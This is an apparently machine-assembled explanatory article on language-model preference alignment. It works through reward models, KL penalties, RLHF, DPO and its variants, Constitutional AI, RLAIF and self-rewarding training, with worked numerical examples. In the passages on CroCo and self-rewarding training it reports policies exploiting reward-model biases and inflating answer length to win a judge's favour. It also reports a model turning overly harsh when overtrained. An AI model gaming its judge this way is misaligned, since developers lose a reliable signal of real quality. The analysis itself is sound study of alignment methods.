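# Fixed preference data and self-generated feedback in language model alignment

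## Where does the feedback that aligns a language model come from?

Preference-based alignment is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at answering requests. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the preference stage, they train the model to make the responses a judge prefers more probable and the others less probable. The judge can be a person, a separate model, or the model being trained.

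### One prompt and two answers

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates preference data with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A recommends an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. Answer B recommends telling the professor "you were busy and didn't have time". A labeller prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make a *preference pair*.

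The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, it assigns every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Alignment training makes A more likely relative to B, in the hope that the policy's responses to unlabelled prompts will shift the same way. Developers also keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before the preference stage, to measure how far the policy has moved.

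A label covers one pair and no more. To get verdicts on responses that nobody has labelled, developers fit a *reward model* to many pairs at once. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. The link between those numbers and the labels is a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

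P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, a difference of 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the rule predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 raises the prediction to about 95 in 100.

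Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a less probable label has a stronger effect on the scores.

Neither the resulting score nor the label behind it has an absolute meaning. According to the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often just the less bad of the two, and both may be wrong. The score also combines many factors into one number. Those listed in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* include helpfulness, honesty, tone, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

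Some preferences cannot be represented by any set of scores. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three people and three answers. Each person ranks the answers consistently, but two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Any scores a reward model assigns will contradict at least one of these majorities.

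### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The original way to use a reward model is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers do not train the policy to maximize the score alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence* between the policy and the reference model, where developers set β.

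KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take a response from the policy, ask how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the responses that the policy gives:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × log( policy(y) / reference(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y to a prompt. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. If A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, a policy that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37. A policy that gives A 0.99 and B 0.01 has a divergence of about 0.64.

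With the scores of 2 and 1 from before, the reference model earns an average reward of 1.5. Raising the probability of the higher-scoring response to 0.9 increases the average reward to 1.9, which leaves 1.53 after the penalty if β is 1. Raising it to 0.99 increases the reward to 1.99 but leaves only 1.35, which is less than the reference model's 1.5. If β is 0.1, the penalty is a tenth as large, and the policy does better at 0.99 than at 0.9. Choosing a small β therefore assumes that the reward model is reliable even when the policy is far from the reference model.

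*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, reaches for the same goal by training the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model.

### Who writes and who judges

In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) argue for separating the algorithm from the data and the feedback, since developers can run DPO on stored pairs or on pairs they create during training. Many surveys instead sort the field by algorithm, with RLHF and DPO as rivals. The separation is more useful here because the choices of data and feedback matter more than the name of the loss function.

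Feedback varies by who wrote the responses and who judged them. The responses may come from a dataset that developers collected beforehand, often from some other model, or the current policy may write them. The judgments may come from a fixed outside source, such as stored human labels, a frozen reward model, a language model with a grading prompt, or a program that checks a mathematical answer against the known one. Developers can also update an outside judge during training, for instance by collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model. Alternatively, the policy can judge the responses itself.

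| Method | Who wrote the responses the policy trains on | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A fixed dataset | A fixed outside judge, usually people whose labels developers stored |
| RLHF, standard form | The current policy | A fixed outside judge: a frozen reward model |
| RLHF with refitting | The current policy | An outside judge that developers update |
| Online DPO | The current policy | An outside judge, usually a fixed reward model |
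| AI feedback with a fixed judge | A fixed dataset or the current policy | A fixed outside judge: a separate language model |
| Self-rewarding training | The policy, in successive rounds | The policy itself |

RLHF involves two sets of responses. An earlier model typically writes the first set, people judge it, and the reward model learns from their judgments. The policy then trains on a second set, which it generates itself and no person sees.

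Online DPO is close to RLHF in this respect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The best and worst responses become a preference pair, and the policy takes one DPO step on that pair before generating more. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge instead of a reward model. The policy generated two responses, and the judge was prompted to choose the better one. Because such judges can favour whichever response comes first, the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores.

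In most of these experiments, the policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models that the team used, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The training was therefore fully online, even though the policy did none of the judging. Guo and colleagues contrast this with self-rewarding training, in which the policy grades its own responses. They note a drawback of that method, which is that the judge can never be larger than the policy because they are the same model. Training counts as online because of where the responses come from and when they are judged, regardless of who or what judges them. The reverse combination is also possible, since a policy could grade stored responses that other models wrote years ago.

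The literature uses terms such as "online" and "on-policy" loosely enough to cause confusion. Gao and colleagues call training online when the preference signal arrives in real time. Lambert notes that people who buy preference data use "on-policy" for responses from the current family of models, though the term strictly means responses from the policy at its latest update. The terms are clearer if they refer only to how the responses are obtained. Offline training uses responses that developers collected beforehand, semi-online training refreshes them at intervals, and online training samples them from the current policy at every step. Self-rewarding training in its original form is semi-online. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes it as repeatedly grading a batch of generated responses and then running DPO on that batch.

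An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that the choice of judge itself affects how well a policy performs. They used online DPO to train two policies on their own responses with the same loss, but one was judged by a frozen reward model and the other by PaLM 2-L. The policy trained with the frozen reward model won fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro and PaLM 2-L are both Google language models, which may have biased the results somewhat toward the policy trained with PaLM 2-L, but the gap is large.

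### Distribution shift and feedback quality

*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the responses in the feedback data and those the policy now produces. Suppose a reward model learned from pairs like the one about the professor, with a courteous answer and a rude one. After some training, the policy no longer writes rude answers and instead produces two courteous emails, one of which invents an illness as the excuse. The reward model still scores both emails, although nothing in the old pairs bears on that comparison.

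Guo and colleagues distinguish two distribution shifts. The first exists from the start because another model wrote the dataset, and the second grows as training changes the policy. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset beforehand reduces only the first. Fresh responses remove both shifts from the policy's own training data. The reward model then faces a shift instead, because it learned from old responses and has to score new ones, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* overstates the benefit of online DPO when it says there is "no distribution shift".

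*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small, weak language model as the annotator for a stronger one. This worked better on stored pairs of responses than on responses that the stronger model generated during training. In a map of the models' internal representations of the responses, the new responses fell in a different region from both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset, and the annotator had trouble telling the new ones apart.

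*Feedback quality* is how well the judge's verdicts match what the developers want. It can be poor even without a shift. For example, a labeller comparing two draft emails in a hurry may pick the longer one because it looks more thorough, although it gets the deadline wrong. This example involves no shift because the emails are the kind of responses the labeller was hired to compare.

Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. Random errors largely cancel over many preference pairs, but consistent biases remain and the policy learns them. The rule has limits, since Lambert also lists consistent biases in human labels, including preferences for long answers, flattery, and responses that open well.

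The two problems often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the harm. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks, with the Skywork reward model as judge for both. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200 and held the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline throughout. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases as it kept adapting to the live scores. That is plausible, but the curve would look much the same if the reward model had become unreliable on unfamiliar Danish text.

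### The limits of fixed human preferences

The feedback originally came from people, and the move away from them began because of cost. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. The difference matters most for online training, which needs new labels as it runs. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in a model's behaviour after about 2,000 training steps, which used some 256,000 samples. Labelling those samples would cost $256,000 at a dollar each with people, or $2,560 at a cent each with a model. Training would also have to wait for people to answer. Model labels were of little use until the models could judge well enough, which Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, dates to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

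Human labels also become outdated. Lambert reports that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, while the model that wrote the responses is already changing. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages, partly to keep the labels current as the model changed. Developers may also change what they want from a model. A conventional reward model then needs new labels and retraining, whereas Guo and colleagues only had to edit the judge's prompt. When they told the judge to favour helpful and very short answers, the average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 on a five-point scale, but stayed slightly above the 3.19 that the model scored before preference training.

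Preference labelling also rests on the assumption that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. This is plainly true for the two replies to the professor. But Guo and colleagues, citing earlier work at Anthropic, point out that higher-quality responses are harder to tell apart. As a policy improves, its pairs of responses become more like the two courteous emails than the courteous one and the rude one, and a labeller who cannot check the stated reason for the delay can judge only the tone.

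## How does a model learn from a fixed set of preferences?

RLHF and offline DPO both start from a fixed set of preference pairs and treat the labels as correct. DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective by a few lines of algebra, and several of DPO's known weaknesses come from assumptions in that derivation.

### The best policy for a fixed reward

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to the labelled pairs and then freeze it, so its scores r(y) stand in for what people want. Written out response by response, the policy's objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, is

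Σ policy(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( policy(y) / reference(y) ) ]

The bracket holds a response's reward after a deduction, which grows as the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model did.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1. A policy that copies the reference model gets an average reward of 1.1 and has no penalty. A policy that always gives the second response gets a reward of 2, but its penalty is log(1/0.3), about 1.20, which leaves 0.80. The best policy is between the two.

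To find it, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β). This gives about 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which sum to 3.78. Dividing by that sum, usually written Z, turns the three numbers back into probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The general formula is

optimal policy(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

The proof, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), rewrites the objective as

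β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ optimal policy)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy. Training can therefore improve only the second term, whose KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same. In the example, the best achievable value is log 3.78, or 1.33. At the optimum, the bracketed quantity is also 1.33 for each of the three responses, so moving probability between them no longer gains anything.

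With β at 10, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, close to the reference model's. With β at 0.1, it gives the second response a probability above 0.999. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for any β and any reward.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model because there are too many possible responses. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3, a Meta model, as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 responses of 100 tokens. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). In each round, the training code subtracts the deduction from the reward model's scores for a fresh batch of responses. Another network, the critic, estimates the final score from each partial response. Tokens that led to a better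 result than the critic's estimate become more likely, and PPO limits how much a single round can gain by changing any token's probability.

The critic takes up memory and needs its own training. RLOO, a simpler algorithm that Zeng and colleagues describe, drops the critic and samples several responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the last one scores 1.33 above the average of the other three, and training raises its probability in proportion to that difference.

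### Turning the optimum into a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by solving the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log( optimal policy(y) / reference(y) ) + β × log Z

In the example, the second response's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The logarithm of 0.59/0.30 is 0.67, and adding log Z, which is 1.33, gives the reward of 2. We can therefore compare a policy's probabilities with the reference model's to find the rewards for which the policy is optimal, up to a constant.

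The constant is the part that nobody can compute, but Bradley and Terry's rule needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is a sum over all responses to one prompt, so it is the same number for both answers in a pair and cancels in the subtraction. If a labeller preferred A to B, what remains is

margin = β × log( policy(A) / reference(A) ) − β × log( policy(B) / reference(B) )

DPO loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) )

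This is the reward model's loss with the scores replaced by β times the policy's log-ratios, which Rafailov and colleagues call the *implicit reward*. Training requires no separate reward model, and every quantity in the loss comes from running the policy and the reference model over existing text.

If the policy raises the log-probability of A by 0.5 and lowers that of B by 1.5 relative to the reference model, A becomes about 1.6 times as likely and B about a fifth as likely. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.05 for A and −0.15 for B, the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693.

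For the policy to predict that A wins 90 comparisons in 100 at this β, the odds of A against B have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes to each token can produce this increase, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A has 200 tokens, making each of them about 12% more likely is enough.

### What a training step does to the two responses

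The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. It scales both changes by β times the probability that the policy's implicit rewards currently assign to B being the better answer. That probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 in the worked pair. It is 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, which the policy ranks wrongly, and 0.12 for a pair with a margin of +2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weight, the model could degenerate.

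Training can lower A's probability even though the loss pushes it up. The two responses often share much of their wording, and the same parameters produce both, so lowering B's probability can lower A's too. The loss does not prevent this because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for A and −4 for B give the same margin of 0.2 as +0.5 and −1.5, although in the first case both responses have become less likely. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The probability that both responses lose must go to responses that nobody compared.

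In their own tests, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO. One task was to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since PPO had access to the true reward in that case, its deficit came from the optimisation. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The largest of these models had six billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

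The derivation assumes the reference model generated the responses. In the Reddit dataset, they came from a model similar to, but not the same as, the one being trained. When the model that generated the responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, which narrows the mismatch.

### Labels that look unanimous

If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and a dataset records many of their votes, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Above that margin, the loss from votes for B rises faster than the loss from votes for A falls. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no opposing votes, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

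Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when A always beats B in the data, Bradley and Terry's rule requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty that was supposed to keep the policy near the reference model stops working. Collecting a few more labels only partly helps, because three people drawn from a population that favours A by 80 to 20 will all choose A about half the time.

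RLHF has the same problem in theory, but in practice developers regularize the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the penalty weighted by β still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that, with two responses and one label per prompt, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model at all. DPO-trained models still resemble their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints in training, such as stopping before the loss gets near its minimum.

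Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimisation*, or IPO, which replaces the unbounded reward with a bounded one. A response's reward becomes the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the source of the dataset. Suppose that source writes A and B equally often and A always wins. A then has a reward of 3/4, because it ties with itself half the time and beats B the other half, and B has 1/4. The difference is 1/2. In the closed-form optimum this corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 1/(2β), and IPO trains the policy towards that gap with a squared error:

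IPO loss = ( log( policy(A) / reference(A) ) − log( policy(B) / reference(B) ) − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1 the target gap is 5.

| Gap between the two log-ratios | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 25 |
| 2 (the worked pair) | 0.598 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 9,025 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the direction within each is informative. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while the IPO loss rises once the gap passes the target. If A and B are the only responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, fully minimizing the DPO loss raises A's probability to 1 at any β. Minimizing the IPO loss raises it to 0.99 when β is 0.1, 0.62 when β is 1, and 0.51 when β is 10.

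Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible actions. DPO converged on a single action at every β they tried, and it assigned zero probability to actions that had never won a comparison. IPO did neither when β was large. Assigning zero probability is the more worrying failure for language models, because many responses in a small dataset appear once and happen to lose.

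IPO still controls only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither loss keeps each response's probability near its reference value, so both responses can still become less likely together. A fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach an IPO loss of zero and still rank a pair wrongly. For example, suppose A is the preferred response, but the reference model gives B a log-probability 8 higher than A's. If the target gap is 5, a policy that meets it exactly still makes B about 20 times as likely as A.

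Hu and colleagues raise a different objection to both losses. At the start of training the margin is zero for every pair, so DPO begins by predicting a 50–50 split, even where the reference model already matches people's preferences. Suppose 75% of people prefer A and the reference model already gives A three times the probability of B. With β at 1, DPO multiplies those odds by another three and ends at nine to one. Hu and colleagues propose a loss that pulls the policy towards a weighted average of the label and the reference model's preference. In this example the labels average 0.75 and the reference model's preference is also 0.75, so the policy stays where it is. Nine to one is the correct result under the RLHF objective, which favours high reward, but it is wrong if the policy should reproduce the spread of human opinion.

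Other researchers have also changed the loss. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) lists versions that learn from unpaired examples, drop the reference model or merge preference learning into supervised fine-tuning. The paper keeps the standard DPO loss but changes which pairs go into it.

### When the policy cannot represent the preferences

The closed-form optimum also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution. A language model cannot, because it has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, and changing any parameter alters the probabilities of many responses at once.

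Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out what DPO does in that case in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assuming unlimited labels from people whose choices follow Bradley and Terry's rule exactly. Under these assumptions, DPO searches the reward functions the policy can express as log-ratios and selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. The measure of closeness is a sum over pairs, each weighted by how often people compared it.

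If the policy can express the true rewards, these weights make no difference, because it can fit every pair perfectly. If it cannot, it must fit some pairs badly, and the weights determine which. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. The learned policy then depends on how the data were collected, and more data of the same kind does not correct the error.

In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. All three are equally likely at the start. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and no value of θ can raise both relative to the third. People compare the responses in pairs and choose according to the true rewards.

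If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the loss depends mostly on people's preference for the first. The model can fit this preference only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second responses, θ falls and the probability of the best response rises. The results below use β = 1.

| Training | First response (reward 2) | Second response (reward 3) | Third response (reward 1) | Average reward |
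|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

The policy in the second row is worse than the untrained policy, even though every comparison is labeled honestly and the supply of labels is unlimited. Missing responses are not the cause, since the starting policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. RLHF cannot fail in this way if its reward model is accurate. The untrained policy is always available and carries no penalty, so the best policy RLHF can find must earn at least as much reward.

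That condition favours RLHF, because a reward model is also a finite network fitted to the same unevenly collected pairs, so it can be misspecified too. The example shows that DPO can go wrong where an accurate reward model would not, but it doesn't show how often developers have an accurate one. Gopalan and colleagues' general results also assume a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. Still, uneven comparison is normal in preference data. With one pair per prompt, the count is one for that pair and zero for every other pair of responses to the same prompt.

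Their proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Unconstrained offsets could account for all of the reward, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore permits only offsets that, if used as rewards, would not move the policy from its starting point. In the example, the first two responses must have equal offsets, so that any gain from raising one cancels the loss from lowering the other. An offset of 1.5 for both, with θ at −0.5, reproduces all three true preferences exactly. The policy then ends up at the third row of the table, whichever pair people compared most. This is still short of the RLHF result in the last row, and the two agree only when β is large.

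For models with many parameters, AuxDPO enforces the constraint approximately, with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions instead, the differences were smaller, with accuracies of 46.6% for DPO, 47.2% for IPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

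These gains do not establish that misspecification was the cause, since an adjustable offset for each response could also absorb wrong labels. A further experiment fits the misspecification explanation better. The researchers limited what the policy could express by freezing most of the network and training only the last layer or a small add-on, and AuxDPO again did significantly better than DPO.

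### What stays fixed during training

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under certain conditions, including that the policy can express any distribution, but they train on different data. In RLHF, a frozen reward model scores new responses from the policy, so the policy can train on prompts without labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model used extra Reddit posts in this way, which their DPO model could not.

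Offline DPO uses a fixed set of responses and preference judgments. The implicit reward changes as the policy trains, but only to fit those judgments, and the policy generates no responses during training. Suppose a policy starts inventing illnesses in its emails to professors. In RLHF, a reward model trained on the old pairs would score such an email, though possibly incorrectly. In offline DPO, such an email would enter the loss only if the dataset already contained one.

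## How does a model produce and judge its own training data?

When a policy writes emails that no dataset contains, someone has to judge them, and human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Language models took over this work in stages. In the earliest method, developers used a model's judgments to train a separate reward model, which they then froze. In self-rewarding training, which followed about a year later, the judge changes as the policy does.

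### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. People write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applies them.

The first stage starts from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommends an app. It is then given stock instructions to identify what is harmful about its answer and to rewrite it. In the published example, the critique mentions invasion of privacy and the revision advises against the plan. The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The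 critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them. The feedback model is given the answers as options A and B, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label is the probability the feedback model assigns to each option. If A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above B. If the label were a single human vote for A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

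These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually gave one option a probability near 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed this, and it caps the target gap at about 0.41.

The policy learns from these verdicts only through a reward model, which is trained on them and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The reward model is then frozen, and the rest is standard RLHF. Bai and colleagues called the procedure *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

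Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because the workers had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. When trained for too long, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

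### Replacing human labels with AI labels

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show whether one kind was as good as the other. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared policies that differed only in whether people or an AI had labelled the reward model's data. The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the AI labeller was the much larger PaLM 2-L. People preferred the policy trained with AI labels to a supervised baseline for 71% of summaries, and the policy trained with human labels for 73%. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about equally often. On prompts that tested for harm, they judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained with human labels and 64% from the baseline.

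A large judge may help only because it is a better model than the policy. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined a common recipe for open models, which fine-tunes a model on GPT-3.5's answers and then runs DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO step often raised win rates by more than ten percentage points, but supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no preference stage, did as well or better. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in this recipe came from using GPT-4, whether as a judge or as a writer.

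A model that judges itself cannot gain in this way, so Lee and colleagues' smaller experiments are more relevant to self-rewarding training. When PaLM 2-XS labelled the summaries instead of PaLM 2-L, it agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the larger model. The resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, and the drop from 71% with the larger labeller was not statistically significant. This fits Lambert's point that random errors largely cancel over many pairs.

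They also tried training without a reward model. For each new response, a prompted judge assigned a probability to every rating from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average. This avoids a problem with frozen reward models, which must score responses that grow less like their training data as the policy changes. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint as the initial policy, and the trained policy beat that checkpoint 66% of the time. The judge stayed frozen, however, so its feedback did not improve as the policy did.

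### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge, so the judge changed during training. They treated judging as another instruction for the model to follow. A model that got better at following instructions might then also become a better judge and give itself better feedback in the next round. They tested the idea on Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that is much less capable than current ones.

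The model first learned from human data how to answer prompts and judge answers. Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, supplied 3,200 prompts with highly ranked answers. It also has several ranked answers to many prompts, which the team turned into judging examples. The rankings came without scores or reasons, so a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers added both, and the team kept its evaluations only when the scores matched the order of the human rankings. Because so many answers scored 4, the team discarded some of those examples, leaving 1,630. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the seed model, M1.

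Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every response three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which takes over both jobs.

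The judge awards a response up to five points, one for each standard in its prompt that the response meets. The standards are that the response is relevant, covers a substantial part of the question, answers its basic elements usefully, reads as a clear and well-organised reply from an AI assistant, and shows expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification and then the total. None of the standards explicitly requires the answer to be true.

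Suppose the model writes four replies to the professor, with average scores of 4.33, 4, 4 and 3.67. DPO trains the model to prefer the first reply to the last and doesn't use the middle two. If the model had scored each reply only once, all four could easily have received a 4, and the prompt would have produced no pair. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

Scoring the whole batch before DPO begins makes the method cheaper than calling a judge at every step of reinforcement learning.

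### What two rounds achieved

Yuan and colleagues count M1 as the first iteration, so their three iterations contain only two rounds of training on the model's own verdicts.

| Measure | M1 (seed data only) | M2 (one round) | M3 (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
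| Agreement with human rankings, by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 picks the better of two answers to each of 805 general requests. M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). On a different set of prompts, M3 beat M2 on 47.7%, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and the later models again had the larger lead over a supervised baseline.

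Longer answers probably explain part of the gain. The average length more than doubled while the win rate doubled, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that estimated quality tends to rise with length. If the judge favours long responses, the loop can amplify that preference, because the next model writes longer responses and the next round's winners come from those.

Self-training improved the model's judging only slightly. A model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the judging examples to the seed data raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added three more points. The test also used answers that people had written. In the loop, the judge ranks four of its own responses to one prompt, which are likely to be more alike, and the agreement figures do not cover that case.

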